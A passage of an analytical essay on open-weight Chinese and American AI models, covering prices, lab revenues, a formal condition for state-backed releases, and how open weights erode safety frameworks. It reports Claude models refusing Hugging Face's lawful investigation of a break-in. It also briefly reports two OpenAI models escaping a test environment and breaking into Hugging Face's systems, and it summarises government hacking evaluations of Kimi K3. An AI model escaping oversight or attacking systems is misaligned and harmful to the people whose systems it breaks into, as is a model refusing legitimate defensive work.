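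The 80% was soon applied to more start-ups than it originally described. VC Cafe applied it to all the firm's AI pitches, and Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* extended it to new AI start-ups in general. Even the corrected figure covers only companies seeking money from one investor. It also counts a start-up that uses Qwen for one minor feature and spends the rest of its budget on Claude.

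### Prices in late 2026

At the top of the market, an open model is cheaper than some closed models of similar ability and no cheaper than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens from Moonshot. Moonshot reports that it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 ($4) and 7.5 points above GPT-6 Astra ($10) on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. But OpenAI also sells GPT-6.1 Sol for $2. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) found Sol comparable to Astra in his own work.

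Input prices alone can mislead, because a coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Providers cache the earlier part and charge much less to read it again. Woolf estimates that these cached reads account for 96–99% of a coding agent's token bill. The prices of new input and output matter more in a job with less repetition. At list prices, one such job with 9.7 million cached tokens, 250,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost the following.

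| Model | Price from | Weights | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Closed | $10 | $1 | $50 | $14.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Closed | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $7.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Closed | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | Closed | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.97 |
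| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | Closed | $1 | $0.10 | $6 | $1.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | July 2026 | Closed | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | Published | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.08 |

Prices are per million tokens, and the Haiku price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task, so the last column is only a rough guide.

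In June, OpenAI's cheapest new model cost 20 times as much as DeepSeek's for this job, but by the end of September its replacement cost about twice as much as DeepSeek's. Some reports overstated the gap. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese article as finding that DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on many tasks and cost "hundreds of times less". GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input, $30 for output and $0.50 for cached input, which is 36, 107 and 179 times the price of V4 Flash. Flash is the small version of V4, and another version is closer to GPT-5.5 in ability.

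### Revenue and margins

Anthropic had revenue of $376 million in the first three months of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the quarter ending in June 2026, according to figures Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic's filing to go public. Its computing costs fell from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue. In that last quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters reported.

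The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly from an accounting charge rather than a price war. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that the charge was $72.4 billion and arose because notes that convert into Anthropic's shares had become more valuable. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that without this charge and several others, including pay in shares, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. The number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to the company rose to 11,900, from 950 in September 2025.

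Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. The open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out that summer and may have contributed to the slowdown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives other explanations, including users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, concern about how Anthropic retains data from Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic still made an adjusted profit in the quarter, with a margin of 11%. But the deepest cuts to Claude prices came in late September and October, too late to affect that quarter's results much.

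Competition from OpenAI explains at least part of the slowdown. OpenRouter analysed about 120,000 businesses that use tools from Anthropic or OpenAI, and found that Anthropic's share of their spending on the two companies fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026). David Zhu, head of the sales software start-up Reevo, told the Journal that his company was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on a single developer. The comparison excludes spending on open models, though companies increasingly use Chinese ones for some tasks, according to the report.

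OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion and its operating loss at $9.3 billion. It also estimates that more than 60% of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumer subscriptions, while about 85% of Anthropic's comes from businesses. Most subscribers are unlikely to run an open model such as Kimi themselves. Open models threaten OpenAI mainly in its sales to developers and companies, so its total revenue is a poor measure of how much business it has lost to them.

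### Why the closed labs cut prices

The best evidence that open models cost closed labs money is that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% on 30 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that the cut came only three weeks after the launch.

OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). A post on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, reports 20% lower serving costs and more than 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. If the two gains multiply, a token costs about 70% of what it did before (0.8 ÷ 1.15), which would pay for a cut of roughly 30%. OpenAI must have funded the rest through earlier savings, a smaller margin or its investors' money.

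The gains also applied to OpenAI's other models, yet it cut the price of the mid-range Terra by only 20% and left the price of the top model, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI cut prices most where cheap open models were strongest. Woolf observes that, at its old price, Luna would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the announcement's chart of quality against cost per task. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 75% price cut for the flagship. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, saw this as aimed at both Claude and the cheap Chinese providers.

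Later price cuts look more like competition between the American labs. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Fifteen days later, Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 at the same prices as GPT-6 Luna, 90% below the previous Haiku for most prompts, according to *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026). It also halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5, matching GPT-6.1 Sol. *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (字母榜, 2026) suggests that Anthropic also wanted to win customers before its shares went on sale.

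Some of the pressure from China probably reached Anthropic through OpenAI. DeepSeek was far cheaper than OpenAI's Luna, OpenAI cut Luna's price, and Anthropic then matched it. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have competed on price anyway, and their costs were falling. Anthropic linked the lower price of Opus 5.5 to its lower computing needs. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) is a good description of Luna's price cut, but it gives the Chinese labs too much credit if it is meant to cover the whole price war.

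### What the labs would have earned otherwise

The number of tokens that Chinese models process is a poor measure of the sales closed labs have lost. A billion input tokens cost $140 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5,000 with GPT-5.5. Some developers who use DeepSeek would otherwise have paid OpenAI the $5,000. Others would have sent far fewer tokens or dropped the project, so OpenAI lost little or no revenue from them.

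Customers have moved some work from closed models to open ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service assistant relied heavily on Qwen, alongside models from OpenAI and Google. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. One investor predicted to Axios that open models would eventually take 95% of companies' queries and leave the other 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Even then, the 5% could be worth more than the rest, because companies would keep their hardest and most expensive work for closed models.

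Customers also leave for reasons other than price, including safety rules that block their work. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

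So far, growth in demand has outweighed these losses. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many models. The average price of a token there had fallen to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by the autumn. Total spending still rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Without open models, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have kept higher prices on their small models for longer and sold somewhat more of them. There is little sign that they lost much of the demanding work.

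A long period of low prices could still hurt Anthropic. Tully finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of its computing contracts. That is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If open models held prices down while demand grew more slowly than Anthropic expects, it would still have to pay for the capacity.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, the day after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Investors learned little from the release itself, because customers had already been using the model for nearly two weeks and Moonshot had announced the date in advance. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

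Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by then, so the companies that open models threaten most had no public share price. Chipmakers' shares fell heavily, but open models need chips too, and a customer who moves from Claude to Kimi still has to rent chips. Investors sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 because they feared that AI would need fewer chips. That sell-off reflected expectations about future demand for chips, and it doesn't measure the sales closed labs lost to R1.

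### American open models

Closed labs would face free competitors even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing. Nvidia has the clearest reason to release open models. It is expanding its Nemotron family because it expects customisable AI to increase demand for its chips and software, according to Axios. Meta was publishing strong models before R1. Amazon, which released Ergo in December 2026, earns money from renting out computers. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched with an open-weight model in July. Brookings also lists Poolside and Reflection in the United States and Mistral in France, and notes that investors have put far less money into such companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

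Some of the American releases might not have happened without competition from China. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 the company published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A closed lab that gives away a small model loses a little revenue, but may prefer that to having developers build on Qwen.

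In early December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier. Without the Chinese models, the best free model would have been Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If Amazon would have built Ergo anyway, the Chinese releases gave customers free models roughly three months more advanced than the American ones. A model six months behind is often good enough for sorting invoices or answering routine complaints, so a closed lab would struggle to charge much for that work even without Chinese competition. The extra three months matter more in coding, where customers still pay for small improvements.

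## When a state gains from backing an open release

A company that publishes a model considers only its own gains and losses from the release. A government can also consider the gains to other firms in the country, and it may value a foreign competitor's losses. It could therefore have reason to fund a release that no private firm would.

### The release condition

Suppose a government can have a model published or leave the developer to sell access to it. Publishing is the better choice for the country when

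s·G + w·L > F + R + C

- **G** is the extra profit that the free model brings to complementary industries around the world, such as cloud computing, and **s** is the share of it that the country's own firms capture.
- **L** is the profit that the foreign seller of a closed model loses, and **w** is the value the government puts on each unit of that loss. At w = 0 the government doesn't care about it.
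- **F** is the cost of making the model.
- **R** is the sales forgone, measured as the profit the country's firms would have made by selling the model after paying for it.
- **C** is the harm the release does at home, for example when criminals use the model against local companies.

R has to be net of F because somebody pays for the model whether it is published or sold. The country ends up with s·G + w·L − F − C if it publishes the model and R if it sells it.

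The earlier example of two monopolists gave G = 1,389 and L = 1,111. If the country's firms capture a fifth of the gain and w is 0.3, the left side is 278 + 333 = 611. With F = 400, R = 50 and C = 100, the right side is 550, so the government has the model published. A firm with the same costs and no interest in the rival's loss would not publish. It would gain only 278, and its costs would be 450 even if it ignored C, which falls mostly on other people.

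If the model becomes good enough to sell and R rises to 300, the right side becomes 800 and the government keeps the model closed. The government switches from open to closed when R passes 111.

| Case | s·G | w·L | F + R + C | Publish? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| State, model hard to sell | 278 | 333 | 550 | Yes |
| Firm with the same costs | 278 | 0 | 550 | No |
| State, model good enough to sell | 278 | 333 | 800 | No |
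| State with w = 0 whose firms capture 40% of the gain | 556 | 0 | 550 | Yes, barely |

The last row matters for the charge of economic warfare because a country whose firms capture enough of the gain should publish even if its government doesn't want to hurt anyone.

Dividing G by share is a simplification, because competition among the firms sharing the gain also reduces it. If five equal hosts compete as in the earlier example, they earn 1,389 together, which is 278 more than the single service seller earned alongside the closed model. A fifth of this increase is 56, so the left side falls to 389 and the government in the first row no longer publishes.

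A government that only permits a release faces an easier test. If a company expects to benefit from publishing, its own expected gains already cover F and R, so the government needs only the effects on everyone else, s·G + w·L, to exceed C. In the example, those effects are 278 even at w = 0, while C is 100, so a government indifferent to American labs' losses would still allow the release. Permission is therefore poor evidence of hostility. Paying the full cost would be better evidence, since in the first row it makes sense only if w is above about 0.25. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found that Chinese AI models and applications get less direct state support than chips do, so Beijing seems closer to permitting releases than to paying for them.

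### Who should publish, and when they should stop

Followers should publish more than leaders because R is smaller for them, as Lerner and Tirole's account of trailing firms implies. According to Lawfare, Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. The qualifier "right now" fits a firm that hopes to charge later.

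Countries with strong manufacturing, chip or cloud industries should also publish more, because their share of the gain is larger. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data improved quality inspection and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. But a government could get much of this benefit by making models cheap at home and charging for them abroad. Publishing them worldwide is justified only if foreign users then buy the country's servers, robots or cloud services, or improve the models.

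A shortage of computing power lowers R too, because a lab that could not have served the customers anyway gives up few sales. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese start-ups as short of capital as well as chips. The chip shortage also lets foreign hosts collect most of the hosting profit, so a country short of chips has to gain from something other than hosting. If this argument is right, giving Chinese labs many more chips would make them publish less.

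Alibaba's recent conduct fits these predictions fairly well. On 16 November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, at $1.50 per million input tokens. Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, the model came without weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba said it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). The company also has more to sell than before. Its AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the September quarter, and revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, 2026).

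Profit may not be the only reason for the closure. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after incidents that raised concern about hacking with open-weight models. This suggests that C had risen as well as R. The company also plans to publish smaller versions, which fits either explanation because smaller models are harder to sell and less dangerous.

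*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year, probably for business reasons, but then published the top Qwen 3.8 model. So Alibaba hasn't moved steadily towards closure either. Like Moonshot before it, Alibaba asked outside hosts of Qwen 3.8 for a share of their revenue. Such a licence raises s without closing the model, so a developer that can enforce it has less reason to stop publishing.

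Kotasthane and colleagues expect the Chinese government to restrict releases only after three changes. First, the industry must shrink from hundreds of labs to between five and eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate. Second, foreign customers must depend on Chinese cloud services enough to stay when the free models stop, which raises R. Third, other countries' open models must be holding down American prices on their own, so that another Chinese release adds little to L. They think the first change is under way, the second is at an early stage and the third has not happened.

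Even then, closing its models would give China bargaining power only until someone else released a comparable open model. Kotasthane and colleagues think a lead of 12 to 18 months would be enough to matter. The best American open model trails the best Chinese one by only about three months, so for now China would lose users by closing and gain little leverage.

### Formal models of openness in an AI race

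*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats publishing as a question of position in a race between companies or countries, rather than of money, as in the condition above. A player's position is its own progress, plus the outside help it gets if it publishes, plus what it learns from models that others publish. Its payoff is its position minus that of its best rival. It therefore publishes when the outside help raises its own position by more than publishing raises its best rival's.

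Suppose the leader is at 100 points and a follower is at 80, and either would gain 5 points from outside help by publishing its model. The leader would also gain 2 points by learning from the follower's model, and the follower would gain 12 from the leader's. If only the follower publishes, it rises to 85 and the leader to 102, which narrows the gap from 20 to 17. If only the leader publishes, it rises to 105 and the follower to 92, which narrows the gap to 13. Since the gap narrows in both cases, the follower publishes and the leader doesn't.

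If the follower has reached 98 and the leader could learn 6 points from its model, publishing would widen the gap from 2 to 3, and the follower should stop publishing. The prediction is the same as before, but here the follower stops because its model has become useful to the leader. Since only the best rival counts, a follower can help any number of weaker competitors without loss, as long as none becomes the best rival.

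Mladenovic and colleagues leave out prices and do not estimate these quantities. Their analysis does show that a rival can learn from the published model, a drawback that the release condition omits. China's commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). If so, American labs recover part of what they lose to competition from free models.

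*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also finds that better models tend to stay closed. It studies a developer that bargains over revenue with a firm that adapts the developer's model. The developer opens the model fully when the bargain leaves it no revenue, and closes it fully when the model starts out strong and the developer gets a moderate share of the revenue. When its share is as large as possible, the developer opens the model partially.

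Habibi adds that the decision depends on which models are already freely available. A good open alternative lowers what a firm can earn from a closed model, but does not change what it would gain by publishing a better one. Each open release therefore makes the next firm more willing to publish. But waiting also has value, because a firm cannot take back a model once it is published.

A government that wants openness may not get it by subsidising AI use. In the formal model of Xu and colleagues, a developer's openness can fall and then rise as customers learn more that is useful only with its own AI model. If k is the strength of this learning and 1.5 is full openness, their formulas give, for one set of values they use, openness of 1.5 at k = 0.1, 0.33 at k = 0.2 and 1.29 at k = 0.25.

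At the strongest of these levels of learning, a subsidy for customers can make the developer give up its low-fee strategy and publish less. The developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so customers pay more overall, and the country is worse off even before counting what the government spent. China subsidises customers' use of AI in roughly this way. When learning is weaker, a small subsidy can instead move the developer from restricted to full openness.

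*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) is the only source here that tries to put numbers on the motives. Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits, since a developer can use what outsiders learn to improve its next model. But their method assumes that firms chose the level of openness that was best for them, and infers the long-term value from those choices. If a firm published a model partly to please officials or hurt a competitor, the method would probably count that motive as long-term value.

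### Influence and standards

A government may also value influence abroad. China's foreign ministry says the country uses open-source models to lower costs for developing countries (People's Daily, *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI*, 2026). *China's AI Rise* (2026), from the French research institute IRIS, links the releases to exports and predicts that weak demand at home will push China to sell AI models and chips abroad in bulk.

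Influence abroad can enter the left side of the condition as a separate gain, I. In the worked example, a government with w = 0 would pay for the release if it valued that influence at more than 272. An outsider who saw only the payment could not tell whether the government wanted influence abroad or losses for American labs.

Downloads measure influence as poorly as they measure use. The most downloaded large model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Luong. A government would gain little leverage over someone who uses that model to label clips. Three other measures would be more useful:

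- **Dependence.** Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one AI model, then comparing what new tasks cost them. Repeating the tasks with a competitor's model would show how much of that experience they lose by switching.
- **Later purchases.** Researchers could check whether ministries and companies that adopt Qwen go on to buy more Chinese cloud services and chips than similar ones that don't.
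- **Standards.** If a Chinese developer sets the standard, toolmakers will support its formats first and other labs will copy them. Luong credits DeepSeek with making two techniques popular, but neither leaves the labs that copied them dependent on DeepSeek.

### What the condition assumes

The condition treats a state as one decision-maker that adds up everyone's gains and losses. Francis (2026), who makes the best case that the releases are an attack, makes this assumption explicitly, modeling China as a "homogeneous and rational actor". In practice, Moonshot's investors bear F and R, Alibaba's cloud business collects part of the gain, and the police deal with some of C. Unless the government compensates it, Moonshot will publish only if it expects to gain from doing so. A security ministry could also block a release that a commerce ministry wants.

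Francis's argument for a positive w is about defence. American investors fund AI mainly to serve civilian customers, but the armed forces use the same technology. If free Chinese models reduce that investment, the United States loses some of its military lead. China's benefit could then be much larger than the sales that American labs lose. Francis adds that training can account for more than half of a major lab's computing costs, so a company that hosts someone else's free model has a large cost advantage.

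The lost sales weaken the United States only if neither investors nor the American government make up the difference, and if other American firms gain little from the release. Francis proposes that the government should guarantee or finance training. In the worked example, firms outside the publishing country capture 80% of G, or 1,111. If all of them were American, their gain would equal the closed lab's loss. A government backing the release would then weaken Anthropic but not the American economy as a whole.

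Washington can also limit the loss directly. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Such orders lower both terms on the left side, because they keep some customers for American labs and reduce what Chinese firms can earn abroad.

Governments may also underestimate C. In the example, publishing stops being worthwhile if C rises from 100 to 161. An additional 1% chance of an incident costing 10,000 would be enough, because it adds 100 to C. Webster doubts that Beijing fears dissidents using open models, because it watches the internet so closely. He takes more seriously the risks of attacks on Chinese systems, help with biological weapons, and damage to China's reputation if a Chinese model caused a disaster.

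Webster also explains that Beijing might feel safe for now because American labs will probably meet new dangers first, which would give Chinese officials time to stop a release. This reasoning is stronger for dangers that come from a model's abilities than for those that depend on who holds it, since American labs can still cut off a dangerous user.

Chinese officials have begun to give these risks more weight. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on some models deployed abroad, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Hosted access would remain exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Days later, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release (*China won’t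 stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The proposal would add oversight to releases that China cannot take back, without restricting the hosted access that earns Chinese firms money.

C covers only harm inside the publishing country, so a release that helps criminals rob foreign hospitals adds nothing to C unless other countries retaliate.

Finally, G and L depend on which models would be free anyway. Suppose, in the earlier example, that someone else already gives away a model that buyers value at 10 less than the paid one. The service seller then earns 2,025 and the closed seller 450. Publishing a free model as good as the paid one raises the service seller's earnings by 475 and eliminates the closed seller's 450. With s = 0.2 and w = 0.3, that is worth 230, while F and C alone come to 500, so a government that would have paid for the first free model has no reason to pay for this one.

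American labs do respond with free models, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists Google's Gemma alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss. The more free models these labs publish, the less money they can lose to another Chinese release.

### China, the United States and France

China fits the condition for publishing better than the other two. It has the factories and a growing cloud industry, and foreign customers distrust its labs as hosts, which keeps R low abroad. It fits less well than it did in 2025 because its best models are now good enough to sell and its officials worry more about misuse. The condition suggests that China will keep publishing small and slightly older models while its richest companies sell their best ones. Moonshot will probably stay open longer than Alibaba because it has less computing power and fewer other products. If Moonshot closes its next flagship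 while still short of chips, that would be evidence against this account.

The United States has the most to lose by publishing frontier models. A free American model as good as Claude would take much of Anthropic's revenue. The US government would count that loss against a release, so its w is negative. The United States also has the largest cloud companies and Nvidia, which gain from any good free model. The government should therefore want American open models strong enough to replace Chinese ones but weaker than what its closed labs sell. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo roughly fit that description.

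The American government also favours open models when American companies provide them, according to Just Security, and it plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary framework for testing new models explicitly exempts open models once they are released. Because free models already exist, Washington has more reason to want American ones among them than it would if everyone kept their models closed.

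France has a capable developer, Mistral, which publishes some of its models, but no cloud company or chip designer on the American or Chinese scale. If French firms captured 3% of the gain in the worked example, they would earn 42. France also has little reason to value American labs' losses. A French government that paid 400 for a free model would mostly subsidise foreign hosts, and companies elsewhere already give such models away.

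France would therefore need a reason that the condition leaves out, such as wanting a model that neither Washington nor Beijing could withhold. But the government could get one without an open release, by paying Mistral to supply the weights privately to ministries and hospitals. Publishing the weights makes more sense if it helps Mistral win customers, or if other European countries share the cost. France's best complement may be electricity, because it exports more electricity than any other European country and is trying to attract data centres. Those data centres can run Qwen or Muse Spark Open just as well as a French model. For India, Kotasthane and colleagues recommend using several countries' models and spending public money on applications, specialised data and fine-tuning. That would suit France too, as long as others keep publishing their models.

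## How an open release weakens another country's safety restrictions

The fourth premise is that published weights undo safety restrictions that one country imposes alone. Users can switch to a free foreign model when a government withdraws the one they had, or when that model refuses to help with their work. Labs can relax their safeguards because a competitor has released a comparable model without them. Lawmakers can soften a rule, or never pass it, because they expect users to switch, so the rule can change even if nobody in the country runs the foreign model.

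### Users who switch

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to briefly withdraw two of the strongest closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and access began to return the next day.

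Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks later, and published the weights on 27 July. Nobody could have replaced Fable with K3 during the 19 days Fable was unavailable. Customers could instead use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the letter to Anthropic did not cover, or the open-weight GLM-5.2. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many users a restriction drives to Chinese models, but it does allow a narrower test of what foreigners could have replaced with K3 at the end of July if the order had stayed in force.

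The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

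The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access.

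So K3 could not have replaced Mythos for writing the most dangerous exploits. It could have replaced Fable for much ordinary work, since its general ability was about three months behind the closed frontier at release. The gap in hacking was also smaller for a criminal than these scores indicate. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

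Few people could run K3 on their own machines, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Most users would have had to rent access from a hosting company, which can watch for misuse if it chooses to.

Safety restrictions can also push away people doing lawful work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because American models refused to help it investigate a break-in. It needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and it kept that evidence in-house by running the model itself. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Such users have good reason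 to keep a Chinese model available even when no government has withdrawn an American one.

### Labs that relax their own rules

Several AI companies have published frameworks that specify which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of danger. Some allow weaker safeguards if competitors don't adopt comparable ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI announced this version, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall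 risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a competitor barely constrains it when the competitor has published its weights. Anyone can strip the safeguards from those weights, so nearly any safeguard on a hosted model offers more protection. The promise not to increase overall risk constrains OpenAI more, because loosening a hosted model could still increase risk if that model is easier to use than the open one or better at the dangerous task.

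OpenAI could now make a plausible case for using the clause in cybersecurity. Its definition of High includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. K3 fell short of that in July. According to Epoch AI, by October GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. But this is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, because the fixes pointed to the vulnerabilities.

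No open model has given OpenAI an excuse to loosen its restrictions at the Critical level, which requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's own model, Astra, came closer to that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful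 developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The policy still commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced weapons, it recommends that the industry protect weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but does not promise that Anthropic will reach that level itself. Further commitments in an appendix apply only when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standards if a competitor behaves badly. A developer that publishes dangerous weights can therefore give OpenAI grounds to lower its standards and keep Anthropic's further commitments from taking effect.

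Open releases probably weren't the main reason for Anthropic's change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer). In February those competitors included OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models were closed, and K3 wasn't released until five months later. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

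A framework without such a clause can still become looser if it measures danger against whatever is already available. Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once someone has published a model with the same ability, the next model no longer uniquely enables it. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic makes a similar comparison with the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a later Chinese release cannot make an American model look safer.

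### Rules that change although nobody adopts the model

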